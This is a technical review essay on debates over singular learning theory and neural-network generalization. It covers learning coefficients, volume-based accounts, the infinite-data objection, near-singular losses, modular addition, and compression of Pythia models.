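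Watanabe's theorem doesn't cover this loss, which is discontinuous and so not analytic. But the summed-error identity still holds, and the free energy stops growing once it reaches −ln P(f). If the learner always guesses the answer to which it assigns the higher probability, each mistake adds at least one bit to the free energy, because the right answer had a probability of at most 1/2. The learner therefore makes at most log₂(1/P(f)) mistakes, whatever order the inputs come in. The most common function in the experiment by Valle Pérez and colleagues had a probability of about 1.1%, so the learner makes at most six mistakes on it. For a function with probability 2^(−128), the limit is 128, which allows a mistake on every input.

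The same model can have a positive exponent if the loss depends on its raw output. For example, suppose the model outputs a single weight w, which is uniform between −2 and 2, and the target is 1. With squared error, the loss is (w − 1)², V(ε) is √ε/2, and the exponent λ is 1/2. If only the sign of the output matters, every positive w is correct, V(ε) is 1/2 for every tolerance below 1, and the exponent is 0.

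Proponents of SLT usually study smooth losses on predicted probabilities or other continuous outputs, while the Oxford group often thresholds the outputs and counts Boolean functions. Thresholding removes the differences in λ. With continuous outputs, a precisely specified function usually has zero volume, so one has to choose a tolerance before comparing volumes, and that choice can change their ranking.

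EleutherAI, Scherlis and Belrose's research group, describes the loss as the parameter-function map followed by a second map, from functions to losses. Only the second map involves the correct labels. The usual λ depends on both maps, so it also differs from a volume measured with the KL divergence, which depends on which inputs one averages over but not on their labels. Such a volume therefore describes the network's own bias.

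### The infinite-data objection

Even if every volume constant were the same, Skalse would object to the limit of large n, because classical theory already explains generalization from unlimited data. In the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse supported this with a theorem about the VC dimension, D, the largest number of inputs that a learner can label in every possible way. For any data distribution, a learner that minimizes its training error on the order of [D + ln(1/δ)]/ε² examples will, with probability 1 − δ, have an error within ε of that of the best function it can express. Any learner with a finite D therefore generalizes given enough data, even if it needs far more than anyone has.

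The best reply is that λ/n is much more precise, because it gives the size of the error rather than an upper bound and depends on the geometry around the truth rather than the capacity of the whole model. Ignoring constants, a learner with D = 1,000,000 needs about 10¹⁰ examples for the classical theorem to guarantee an error within 0.01 of the best. If the learner can represent the truth exactly, a stronger version of the theorem lowers this to about 10⁸. In the earlier example with λ = 1,000, Watanabe's formula gave an excess error of 0.01 after 100,000 examples. The comparison is not quite fair, because the classical theorem covers classification error for any learner that minimizes training error, whereas Watanabe's formula covers the log loss of a Bayesian average. But it shows that two guarantees about large n can differ greatly in content.

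Murfet gave a version of the formula that is closer to ordinary test error. A single setting of the weights drawn from the posterior has an expected loss of about L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the losses on individual examples vary across the posterior. Explaining why networks predict well then means explaining why L₀, λ and ν are all small on natural data. Skalse agreed that reducing the question to these three quantities is relevant and nontrivial.

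The sharper formula answers Skalse's question about small data only if it already applies at the sample sizes people use. Murfet considers this an empirical matter and reported that the free-energy formula had worked surprisingly well on fairly small data sets in a toy model. Whether it does so for large language models remains open. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, however, cautions that the approximation becomes exact as n goes to infinity but can have very large errors on finite data when there are many weights. The essay recommends describing what researchers measure in terms from physics, such as free energy and heat capacity, because those quantities exist at every sample size.

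Foré suggested that the disagreement was partly about what people want from a theory, and proposed retitling Skalse's post to say that the deep learning community is interested in something SLT doesn't currently provide. Foré thought Skalse's explanation could count as part of a broader theory of singular models, and that one could study whether it implies upper or lower bounds on λ.

### What the limit adds to counting

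In *My impression of singular learning theory*, Erdil (2023) does not use the limit. A computer stores each weight as a finite string of bits, so a network has finitely many weight settings, and in principle one can count how many compute each function. Erdil defines a function's complexity as minus the logarithm of its share of the settings. With a uniform prior, this is −log P(f). If training acts like a noisy random search that favors low loss, the chance of ending at a function depends only on its loss and its share of the settings. Erdil asks what SLT adds to this.

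One commenter replied that the definition of λ in terms of volume is essentially Erdil's count and requires only calculus, and that algebraic geometry is needed only to calculate λ. Another wrote that the idea of a degenerate map biased towards simple functions goes back to the 1990s. This commenter added that SLT's contribution is the result that nearly optimal weights cluster around singular points as the tolerance shrinks.

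With continuous weights, every optimal setting has others nearby that are almost as good, at every scale. Erdil accepted that this clustering does not occur when the number of settings is finite. There is then a gap between the best loss and the second-best, and with enough data the second-best settings cease to matter. For example, if a single weight can only take multiples of 0.001 and the loss is w², the second-best loss is 10⁻⁶. The curve of ln V has a slope of about 1/2 at tolerances well above 10⁻⁶ and is flat below it, as with thresholded outputs.

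Erdil doubted that the continuous limit matters for generalization, because if it did, networks should have become worse as engineers switched to less precise numbers. This is a good argument against relying on arbitrarily small tolerances, but it doesn't show that the slope is irrelevant. In the example with one weight, the grid would hardly affect a learner with 10,000 examples, and the learner's error would still depend on the slope of 1/2.

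A commenter offered a case where the two approaches seem to differ. The model is f(x) = θ₁θ₂x and the target is the zero function, so the best settings form a cross. Erdil's complexity can't distinguish between these settings because they all compute the same function. SLT predicts that the weights end up near the center, where the two lines meet. Erdil replied that counting gives a similar answer if you round the functions first, because many settings near the center compute functions that round to zero.

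The pull towards the center is real but extremely weak. If both weights are uniform between −1 and 1, the share of V(ε) in which both are within r of zero is

1 − 2 ln(1/r) / (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

provided that r² is at least √ε. For r = 0.1, the share is 42% at ε = 10⁻⁶. It doesn't reach 90% until ε is about 10⁻³⁹, which corresponds to some 10³⁹ examples. The concentration is this slow because the crossing raises m and leaves λ at 1/2.

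Erdil also asked why it matters for generalization which of these weights training finds, since they all compute the same function. The commenter conceded the point for this example, but suggested that it could matter if training stopped early, or if weights that fit the training data perfectly gave different answers on new inputs. The commenter left open whether the weights that SLT favors would then generalize better. Watanabe's theorems do not settle this, because they define the optimal weights by their loss on all possible data. If the model can represent the truth, all of those weights make the same predictions on that data, and λ determines only how quickly the learner's remaining error disappears.

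## Whether real networks are governed by singular points

If the posterior concentrated on a few highly singular points, researchers might learn how a network generalizes by studying those points. Skalse doubts that it does, because the theorem behind this claim assumes an analytic loss and unlimited data. Dmitry Vaintrob, who has used the λ estimator in published research, objected more broadly in 2025 that the networks people train are usually too far from the limit for singularities to describe them, even if training is perfectly Bayesian.

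### Two losses with the same minima

Skalse's example has two weights, x and y, and the loss min(|x|, |y|). The loss is zero on both axes, so its best settings form the same cross as those of x²y². With both weights distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, the settings with a loss below ε form two straight strips of constant width. As ε shrinks, the share of the strips' area in which both weights are within 0.1 of zero approaches 10%, the same as the share of the cross's length that lies there. A random walk among low-loss settings would visit the crossing about twice as often as any other spot on the cross, because two strips meet there, but would spend most of its time elsewhere.

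For x²y², the strips widen towards the center. At a distance t from the center, a strip extends about √ε/t to either side, so it is ten times as wide at t = 0.1 as at t = 1. The table uses the formula for this share from the discussion of Erdil's argument, with ε = 1/n.

| Examples | Share near the crossing, x²y² | Share near the crossing, min(\|x\|, \|y\|) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 18% | 10% |
| 10⁶ | 42% | 10% |
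| 10⁹ | 59% | 10% |
| 10¹² | 69% | 10% |

Even for x²y², where the concentration grows with ln n, a trillion examples leave almost a third of the volume outside the central square.

Skalse correctly points out that an analytic approximation to min(|x|, |y|) would be flatter around the crossing and so would attract the posterior, but the attraction can be negligible. For example, the loss x²y²/(x² + y² + 0.0001) is analytic and behaves much like min(x², y²) except within about 0.01 of the center, where it is nearly proportional to x²y². It therefore has the same λ and m as x²y², yet only about 11% of the posterior is near the crossing at a million examples and 14% at a trillion. This matters for ReLU networks, whose losses have corners. Watanabe's theorem applies if ReLU is replaced with an almost identical smooth function, but the singularities it describes may influence the posterior only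 at absurdly large sample sizes.

### Why high dimension makes the limit remote

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob accepts both the Bayesian picture of training and Watanabe's theorem, but expects large errors in big networks because the theorem holds the number of weights fixed while the number of examples grows. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to remove the error grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights.

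A simple example shows how this can happen. A model has 1,000 pairs of weights, each weight is uniform between −1 and 1, and the loss is the sum of (w₁w₂)² over the pairs. Then λ = 500 and m = 1,001. At a million examples, λ ln n is about 6,900, but the true free energy is about 4,960. Adding the multiplicity term and the correct constant brings the prediction to about 5,100. The remaining error is 0.13 per pair, but over 1,000 pairs it adds up to 133, or a factor of about 10⁵⁸ in posterior odds. The error falls only as 1/ln n, so getting it below 1 would take about e¹⁹⁶⁰ examples, which is nearly one factor of e for each of the 2,000 weights.

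However, the same loss shows that the answer depends on what one wants to predict. The formula is far too inaccurate here to compare the probabilities of two regions, but it predicts the error rate tolerably well. At a million examples, the slope of the free energy against ln n is about 437, so λ = 500 predicts the Bayesian error to within 15%.

Vaintrob concedes that this argument is weak by itself. Mathematicians often find that a worst case requires exponential time while ordinary cases finish quickly.

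### Near-singular losses

The second part of the objection is that degeneracy has to be exact. Suppose the loss is w⁴ + δ²w² with δ = 0.1. The δ²w² term is larger than w⁴ only when |w| is below 0.1. At tolerances well above δ⁴, or 0.0001, the loss looks like w⁴ and the volume shrinks with an exponent near 1/4. Below that, the loss looks like an ordinary quadratic bowl and the exponent is 1/2.

| Tolerance ε | V(ε) | V(ε) for w⁴ alone | Slope of ln V |
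|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.308 | 0.316 | 0.26 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.164 | 0.178 | 0.29 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.36 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.46 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.50 |

Watanabe's λ is exactly 1/2 here, and the minimum isn't degenerate. The same would be true for δ = 0.001, but the change would come at a tolerance of about 10⁻¹².

Almost any small perturbation has this effect, and Vaintrob lists several expected in real networks. A network may approximate a smooth function with S-shaped curves, or a continuous Fourier transform with a discrete one, and computers store weights with limited precision. The architecture guarantees that some degeneracies survive, such as those from rescaling ReLU neurons, but Vaintrob considers these too small to account for the degeneracy that experiments detect.

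The theory can still be useful when the loss is only nearly singular. With 1,000 examples, a learner with this loss behaves much more as if λ were 1/4 than 1/2, so the idealized loss w⁴ is the more useful model. Vaintrob therefore asks whether a real learning problem has an exactly singular loss that is close enough to the true one and whose singularities describe learning at the sample sizes people use. Vaintrob thinks there is no such loss in two cases.

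### Modular addition and the distribution of neurons

The first case is a network that learns to add two numbers modulo a prime P, as on a clock with P hours. Networks trained on this task often show grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy after a long period of poor performance. Vaintrob relies on a "mean field" calculation without naming the paper, but the description matches *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023). That paper covers a network with one hidden layer, trained on squared error by noisy gradient descent until its weights are samples from a Bayesian posterior.

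When the hidden layer is very wide and its output weights are suitably small, the neurons affect one another only through the network's average error. The calculation is then circular, because each neuron depends on the average error and the average error depends on the neurons.

1. Assume a value for the error that remains after training.
2. Work out the distribution of one neuron's input weights. The prior favors small weights, and the remaining error favors weights that would reduce it.
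3. Average the outputs of many neurons drawn independently from that distribution, and compute the error that remains. It has to equal the value assumed in step 1.

Rubin and colleagues solved these equations for 1,000 neurons and P = 401. When the noise, σ², fell to about 0.227, some neurons began to specialize in periodic patterns useful for the task while the rest stayed near zero. They compare this to droplets forming in water vapor. Below about 0.175, almost all neurons had specialized. The remaining error fell by 30% between these two noise levels.

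Vaintrob infers that the leading term of the free energy is the contribution per neuron times the number of neurons. That contribution is an integral over the whole distribution of neurons, so no single basin determines it, and it need not resemble the rational exponents of SLT.

A much simpler model has the same structure. Suppose a network's output is the average of 1,000 weights, each uniform between −1 and 1, and the correct output is 0.5. The perfect fits form a flat surface, so λ is 1/2. But random weights usually average close to zero, and few settings average 0.5. Their rarity adds about 0.41 nats per weight to the free energy, or 409 in total, while λ ln n is only about 7 at a million examples. The slope of the free energy against ln n is about 92 at a thousand examples, 53 at ten thousand, 8 at a hundred thousand and 1.3 at a million. It gets close to 1/2 only when n is far larger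 than the square of the number of weights. At smaller n, measuring the slope gives information about the distribution of the weights but almost none about the geometry of the perfect fits.

The evidence for modular addition is weaker than Vaintrob implies by writing that experiment verifies the prediction. Rubin and colleagues solved their equations for modular addition numerically and found the solutions consistent with earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov. Their own experiments, with 200 networks, used a different task, whose target is a linear function plus a cubic correction. On that task, the predicted distribution of weights fitted better as they scaled up the network. For modular addition, they added an unusual penalty on large weights to make the equations tractable, and they treated all P² possible sums as training data, which leaves no unseen examples. They did not compute a learning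 coefficient, so the conclusion about SLT is Vaintrob's.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that trained two-layer networks solve the task by a kind of majority vote, in which many neurons contribute periodic signals. The answer therefore depends on the whole population of neurons, as in the mean-field calculation.

### Matrices without a gap

In the second case, which Vaintrob regards as "particularly damning", a two-layer linear network has to learn two matrices whose product is a given matrix W. This is also a rough model of LoRA, a method that adjusts a large weight matrix by training two thin ones. The network's performance depends on W's singular values, which measure how strongly W stretches its inputs along different directions. The rank of W is the number of nonzero singular values.

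The learning coefficients of linear networks are well studied, for instance in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025). For two factors of 1,000 by 1,000, λ is about 399,000 if W has rank 100 and 500,000 if it has full rank. The lower value requires the other 900 singular values to be exactly zero. It also requires the number of examples to be much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value.

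Vaintrob reports that most singular values of real weight matrices roughly follow a power law, with the i-th value equal to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. Applying SLT would require choosing a cutoff and treating every value beyond it as zero. But if α = 0.4, the 101st value is only 0.4% smaller than the 100th. For a cutoff between them to work, n would have to be much larger than 39.8, so that the 100th value counts as nonzero, and much smaller than 40.1, so that the 101st counts as zero. No n satisfies both conditions, and moving the cutoff doesn't help. In a matrix with 1,000 singular values, this cutoff would also discard 47% of the sum of squares.

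As n grows, more of the singular values can be distinguished from zero. If the threshold is 1/√n, about 18 of the 1,000 values are distinguishable with ten examples, about 316 with a hundred, and nearly all with 250. A fixed cutoff gives a single λ, but the true slope changes throughout this range. Vaintrob makes the stronger claim that the singular approximation gets even the power law of the free energy wrong, but leaves out the derivation.

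This argument is convincing about the power law but less convincing about networks. Vaintrob acknowledges that the few singular values outside the power law might matter most, and that factoring one matrix with all other weights frozen may be a poor model of learning. A matrix with a few large singular values and a sharp drop after them would fit SLT much better.

### Slopes at a chosen scale

The best reply for SLT is that its experiments never needed the exact limit. The estimator multiplies the average rise in loss around a trained network by a finite nβ. For the loss w⁴ + 0.01w², it would give about 0.30 at nβ = 1,000, 0.37 at 10,000 and 0.49 at a million. Each value is a valid effective slope, which describes how volume changes at roughly the tolerance 1/(nβ).

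Zhongtian Chen and Murfet develop a version of this idea for language models in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They break the distribution of text into patterns, or modes, and order them by strength. When the patterns are pairs of adjacent tokens, the strength of each is the square root of the pair's probability. They prove that, under certain conditions, deleting the weak modes barely changes the estimate of λ. A researcher who measures λ on the full distribution is therefore in effect measuring it on the simplified one. Raising β brings rarer patterns into the measurement.

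This would also explain why estimates of λ look sensible for large language models, even though the theory defines λ at a minimum of the loss and a large language model at the end of training is probably not at one. Chen and Murfet suggest that the model may be at a minimum for the patterns it has learned so far, but their proof requires demanding conditions. With the settings used for Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion weights, the gradient must change slowly, which roughly means that no curvature exceeds 30. They found no measurements for large transformers, and the figure they cite for a small ResNet is 150.

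Vaintrob had already recommended measuring λ at many temperatures (values of 1/β). In *Memorization-generalization in practice*, Vaintrob predicts that the estimate will stay flat over some temperature ranges and jump where the added noise destroys another of the network's mechanisms, starting with those that reduce the loss least for their complexity. A commenter objected that changing the temperature only multiplies the loss by a constant, which cannot affect λ. That is true of the exact λ, but the effective slope does change, as the w⁴ example shows. Chen and Murfet cite a companion post, *The generalization phase diagram*, for the importance of varying the temperature, and note that experiments on transformers had hardly studied it. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) warns that if the temperature is too high, making nβ too small, the sampler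 may move into other basins, and the estimate is then no longer local.

The two sides nearly agree on what the experiments measure. Vaintrob praises work by Timaeus, the research organization Murfet is affiliated with, including its studies of attention heads and of how a network responds to small changes in its training data. But Vaintrob objects to naming this work after singularities, because thermodynamic quantities such as heat capacity do not depend on them. In physics, a system whose energy rises by λ for each unit of temperature has a heat capacity of λ, and each direction in which the energy is quadratic contributes 1/2. In *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017), LaMont and Wiggins used this analogy to define a "learning capacity" for statistical models, with sample size in the role of inverse temperature.

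A search found no direct answer to Vaintrob from Timaeus researchers in 2025 or 2026. Chen and Murfet's paper comes closest, but it does not address the critique. In a later online discussion, a defender of SLT argued that physicists routinely use such expansions far from the limit, and that only experiments can show where they fail. A critic replied that one can also compare the sizes of the terms on paper, and guessed that networks usually generalize before the terms SLT treats as dominant actually dominate.

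Dividing the effective slope of the free energy by n gives roughly the expected Bayesian error with or without singular points, so one of the theory's most useful results survives. But the slope has to be measured at the right scale, with β = 1 and over all the weights that matter to the posterior. The experiments on Pythia-6.9B used nβ = 10, which is far coarser than the scale of its training set. Ji and colleagues' estimates for Pythia-1B were still rising steeply with nβ at the highest values they tried, so a measurement at one scale is little help in estimating the slope at another. A coarse measurement may still reveal a good deal about a network's internal structure, but it cannot replace the λ in Watanabe's formula for prediction error.

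## Whether simpler functions have more degenerate parameters

SLT can explain why networks predict well from few examples only if simple functions tend to have low λ, and the Oxford account can do so only if they tend to have large volume. Skalse and Hoogland both expect simple functions to tend to have low λ in real networks. The usual argument for either claim is that a simple function needs few of a network's weights, so the rest are free to vary.

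### A target with a neuron to spare

A commenter on Skalse's post worked through a small case of this argument. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generated the data, and we fit it with a network that has four. The perfect fits then include continuous families of weights that would not exist if the target needed all four neurons.

A network with one input, four tanh neurons and no output bias has 12 parameters, because each neuron has an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight. If the target needs all four neurons, we can still swap neurons or flip all the signs of one neuron, but no continuous change preserves the function, so there are no free directions. The loss rises quadratically in every direction around each perfect fit, so λ = 12/2 = 6.

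If the target needs only three neurons, the fourth can be redundant in three ways.

- **Its outgoing weight is zero.** Its incoming weight and bias can then take any values, which gives two free directions. The loss is quadratic in the other ten, so λ = 5.
- **It copies another neuron.** The two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, and can share the outgoing weight in any proportion. This gives only one free direction, but in two others the loss rises as a fourth power, because small differences between the copies nearly cancel. Nine quadratic directions and two quartic ones give λ = 9/2 + 2/4 = 5.
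- **Its incoming weight and bias are both zero.** The outgoing weight can then take any value. The other 11 directions are quadratic, so λ = 5.5.

λ is the lowest of these values, 5. The first two families intersect where the fourth neuron is a copy of another and has zero outgoing weight, which raises m to 2 but leaves λ at 5.

| Neurons the target needs | Free directions with the spare neurons' outgoing weights at zero | λ |
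|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | at most 4 |
| 1 | 6 | at most 3 |

The last two rows are upper bounds because several spare neurons can interact and lower λ further, as in the earlier example of two neurons that have to output zero. When the tolerance is small, making it ten times stricter shrinks the region of good weights by a factor of about a million for the four-neuron target and about a hundred thousand for the three-neuron target.

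The commenter thought this argument came closer to a proof in the SLT setting than in Skalse's. The theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues about narrow teachers and wide students is a volume version of the same argument. The spare-neuron argument therefore supports both accounts, as long as "simple" means "computable by a small network".

### Breakpoints that slide

Hoogland's favorite example of a local degeneracy is a ReLU network with one input. Its output is piecewise linear, and in a network with one hidden layer each neuron contributes one breakpoint. If two adjacent pieces have the same slope, the breakpoint between them disappears from the function, and its position can change without affecting the output. A function with fewer visible breakpoints leaves more of the network's breakpoints free to move.

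Rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change the function, so the neuron's three weights amount to two quantities, the position of the breakpoint and the change in slope there. Both must be correct if the breakpoint is visible, so it adds 1 to λ, while a hidden breakpoint adds only 1/2 because its slope change must be zero but its position can vary.

Hoogland says that the hidden breakpoint can slide only as far as the next one. With one hidden layer, a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero can in fact slide past the others, but with two layers the limit is real. For example, the function

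ReLU(ReLU(x − s) − (t − s))

is the same as ReLU(x − t) for every s up to t. The inner breakpoint at s is invisible and can slide if the outer bias moves with it. Once s passes t, the function changes.

If the inputs are confined to an interval, a spare ReLU neuron that is off throughout the interval adds nothing to λ, because small changes to its weights have no effect. A target that starts flat and has k breakpoints therefore has a λ of about k in a one-layer ReLU network of any width.

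But a function with more breakpoints can have a shorter description. In such a network, a function with ten breakpoints at irregular positions has λ = 10, while a regular zigzag with 128 equal pieces has λ ≈ 128. The zigzag has a much shorter description because a program can produce it by folding the interval in half seven times.

A deep network can do the same folding. The function 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½) folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half, and seven such layers produce the zigzag with 14 neurons and 43 parameters. Since λ can't exceed half the number of parameters, it is at most 21.5. So λ for the same function is at least six times as high in a shallow network as in a deep one.

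### The universality conjecture

Skalse made the same point in general terms, replying to Hoogland that the link between simplicity and degeneracy depends on how parameters represent functions. Hoogland answered with an analogy from physics. Near a critical point, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, very different materials follow the same laws, and their symmetries determine which laws. Physicists call this universality, and large random matrices show something similar. Hoogland suggested that universality also applies to networks, whose parameter-function maps determine their symmetries. If so, most other architectural details would be irrelevant to what networks learn, and studying them could distract researchers from the geometry of the loss.

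Changing the programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. Hoogland also proposed a "wild conjecture" that changing the model class has a similar effect on λ, after a suitable monotonic rescaling. Skalse objected that λ has a maximum and a minimum within each class, so a large enough constant makes the conjecture trivially true. Hoogland suggested restricting the rescaling, but they didn't arrive at a precise version in the discussion.

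Zigzags show how hard it would be to find one. For a zigzag with 2^k pieces, λ grows like 2^k in a one-layer network but is at most 3k + ½ in a network with k layers, so no constant bounds the gap as k grows. Taking the logarithm of the one-layer λ would make the two comparable for zigzags, but probably not for irregular functions with equally many breakpoints, because most of these need far more weights than zigzags do in a deep network.

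Skalse argues against universality because architectures generalize in noticeably different ways. Convolutional networks generalize differently from fully connected ones, and transformers differently from LSTMs, an older design for processing sequences. Skalse attributes these differences to the parameter-function map. The experiments by Teney and colleagues support the same conclusion, since replacing ReLU with another activation changed which versions of a task the networks could learn.

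Hoogland accepted that one needs to understand the map and that λ alone may not "solve" generalization, but made the more ambitious claim that the whole loss landscape might contain all the relevant information. Skalse first replied that with unlimited data the landscape does determine the map over the data distribution, then retracted this except for noiseless binary classification. A simple counterexample supports the retraction. If the correct output is always zero and the loss is squared error, reversing the sign of a network's output changes the map but not the landscape.

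### Small networks and real data

The spare-neuron argument explains why a network would learn a three-neuron target more easily than a four-neuron one. It explains good generalization only if real data resemble the output of small networks. Skalse therefore asked whether the argument just assumes that networks' inductive bias matches people's prior beliefs about the world.

The commenter said no. The assumption was that smaller networks better match the process that generates the data, which is a claim about the world and not about anyone's beliefs. Skalse answered that the two assumptions are equivalent if we also assume that networks favor functions that small networks can compute.

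They agreed on more than this exchange suggests. Skalse conceded the mathematical half of the argument, saying that the added claim is "not too difficult to justify". Skalse also thought that the argument could probably be turned into a proof in either setting, assuming, for example, that learning is Bayesian and that a small network generates the data. SLT and the Oxford account both still need an assumption about the world.

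This assumption is also more specific than Occam's razor. A short program can compute the zigzag, but no small one-layer network can. If most functions we wanted to learn were zigzags, they would be simple in Kolmogorov's sense but still hard for shallow networks to learn.

### Tests on small networks

An early experiment gave weak support to the idea that λ rises with the complexity of the target. In 2020, Murfet and colleagues used a network with two inputs, five hidden neurons and 21 parameters. They built targets from three, four or five neurons arranged symmetrically around the origin, and estimated λ from 1,000 examples of each. They repeated the experiment with SiLU, a smooth function that closely approximated ReLU at their settings.

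| Neurons in the target | Estimated λ, ReLU | Estimated λ, SiLU | λ from counting directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.526 | 0.522 | at most 5 |
| 4 | 0.540 | 0.539 | at most 6.5 |
| 5 | 0.555 | 0.556 | 8 |

The estimates rise in the predicted order for both activations. But each step is only about 0.015, and most of the standard deviations are between 0.02 and 0.03.

A bigger problem is that the estimates seem far too low. For the five-neuron target, a direct calculation suggests that the loss is quadratic around the set of perfect fits. With two inputs, each ReLU neuron is described by three quantities once we ignore rescaling, and the output bias adds one more, for a total of 16. When the target uses all five neurons, any small change in these quantities changes the function in direct proportion, so the loss is quadratic in 16 directions and λ is 8. Murfet and colleagues noted that λ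 would be 8 if the loss were quadratic, but they inferred from the much lower estimate that it is not. The estimates are about 14 times too low for this target, so they probably reflect the scale at which the sampler explored the weights, or a failure to explore them properly.

Modular addition allows a more direct comparison, because a network can fit the training examples either by memorizing them or by learning the rule. A table of all sums modulo 53 has 2,809 entries of almost 6 bits each, or about 16,000 bits, while the rule takes one line of code. Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery compared memorizing and generalizing networks, and Vaintrob reports in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the λ estimator tracked the description length of the learned algorithm. Proponents of SLT need this relationship to hold, but the result covers only one artificial task.

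### Compressing language models

Nobody knows the complexity of the function a large language model has learned, so researchers have compared λ with how far they can compress the weights. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) did this for Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and looked for the coarsest spacing that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. A model that needs finer spacing is less compressible.

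Across checkpoints of models with up to 6.9 billion weights, the required number of levels rose with the estimated λ. Urdshals and colleagues excluded some checkpoints and fitted straight lines to the rest, with an R² of 0.98. Other compression methods, including replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones, also tended to work less well at higher λ.

They explain the relationship by imagining a small cube around the trained weights, with sides as long as the rounding step h. If there are d weights, the cube's volume is h^d. Rounding is safe if the cube fits inside the region where the loss rises by less than ε. If we require only that the cube's volume be no larger than that region's, and ignore constants and logarithms, then h^d ≤ ε^λ. The number of bits needed per weight is therefore about

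(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

This is a heuristic, because a cube can have less volume than a long, thin region and still not fit inside it. The formula also makes the number of bits proportional to λ, whereas the straight lines show the number of levels, which grows exponentially with the number of bits. Over a narrow range, the two relationships are hard to tell apart. At ε = 0.5 the formula gives λ/d, which can't exceed half a bit per weight. No scheme that rounds each weight separately can use so few bits, so the constants the formula omits must matter a lot.

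A simpler reason for caution is that λ and the required number of levels both increased during training within each model, and any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated. The models' loss also changed as they learned more, so the experiment doesn't compare simple and complex functions that fit the data equally well. It does give independent evidence that estimates of λ measure something real about large models, which was one of its aims.

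### What a short code means

Urdshals and colleagues also prove a theorem about description length. A sender wants to transmit n examples to a receiver who knows the network's architecture. The sender first identifies one of a finite list of distributions that the network can represent, then encodes the data using that distribution. There is a code of this kind whose length exceeds the best possible by

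λ ln n − (m−1) ln ln n + O(1)

The best possible code here is one designed with knowledge of the true distribution. The theorem requires independent examples, a finite set of possible outcomes, a true distribution that the network can represent exactly, and probabilities that never fall below some fixed positive number.

The proof gives each distribution a code length equal to minus the logarithm of its share of weight space, so a "short" code means a large volume for this architecture. The theorem doesn't involve Kolmogorov complexity, and it applies equally well to a model whose largest regions of weight space compute complicated functions, so it doesn't prove that low λ means simplicity.

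### Programs with unused symbols

The link to program length is clearest in models made of programs. Bushnaq considers a learner that starts with equal probability on every program of some fixed, large length. Suppose the length is 1,000 bits and the shortest program for a function has 100 bits. We can append any 900 bits that the computer never reads, so at least 2⁹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs compute the function, a share of at least 2^(−100). The uniform prior over programs strongly favors simple functions. The learner's total expected error, beyond the unavoidable randomness in the labels, is at most about the length of the shortest program that generates the labels. If we limit the programs' time and memory, a similar bound holds relative to any program that predicts well within the limits.

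The unread bits correspond to spare neurons, so one might expect the same result for networks. Bushnaq splits this expectation into two conjectures. The first is that a program-based learner does nearly as well as any network, because a program can simulate a network. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true. The second is that a network-based learner does nearly as well as any program, which would give networks a bias towards short programs. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, because the definition of a network used here also covers families of polynomials.

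The second conjecture might still hold for architectures that can simulate a general computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps. But Bushnaq had not managed to prove it, because it is hard to design a network whose unused weights can take any value without interfering with the computation. In the tanh example, the spare neuron had no effect on the output only if its outgoing weight was zero, or if its other weights satisfied some equally exact condition. This requirement added 1/2 to λ, whereas an unread bit adds nothing to a program's complexity.

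### Programs with errors

Murfet has studied noisy Turing machines, a model class between programs and networks. These are abstract computers that sometimes misread the symbols of their programs. The probabilities of the different misreadings are continuous parameters. An ordinary program is the point where they are all zero, so λ is well defined for it.

Murfet says earlier work had shown that λ in this setting is, in a sense, a lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity. The argument again pads a short program with unused symbols. Misreading these does no harm, so only the used symbols can add to λ, and a function with a short program must have a low λ. But a function with a low λ could still need a long program. The coding-theorem bound doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that functions with large volume are simple.

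In *Simple versus Short* (2024), Murfet argues that a program with low λ need not be short, because error correction also lowers λ. Suppose the machine reads a certain symbol once, misreads it with probability w, and gives the wrong answer whenever it does. The loss behaves like the square of the chance of a wrong answer, so it is proportional to w², and λ is 1/2. If the machine instead reads the symbol three times and goes with the majority, it fails only if it misreads the symbol at least twice. The chance of this is about 3w², so the loss is proportional to w⁴ and λ falls to 1/4, even though the program is longer.

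Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, prove a general version. If a program gives the right answers despite any C misreadings of the permitted kinds, then

λ ≤ d/(2(C + 1))

Here d is the number of independent ways the permitted misreadings can vary. The theorem covers only errors from a set chosen in advance. If every error were possible, a misreading at the last step could change the answer, and no later step could correct it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a program with error correction has a lower λ than a shorter program when all possible errors count, including errors in the voting procedure.

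Murfet and Troiani also show that the loss near a program depends on which misreadings change the answer for which inputs. Two programs for the same function can therefore have different geometries, and the posterior can favor one over the other. In the Oxford account, by contrast, only the total volume of all the programs for a function matters. Two programs for the same function can also have the same λ. Murfet and Troiani calculated λ for a single type of error in two machines that detect whether a string contains the letter A, and got 1/2 for both.

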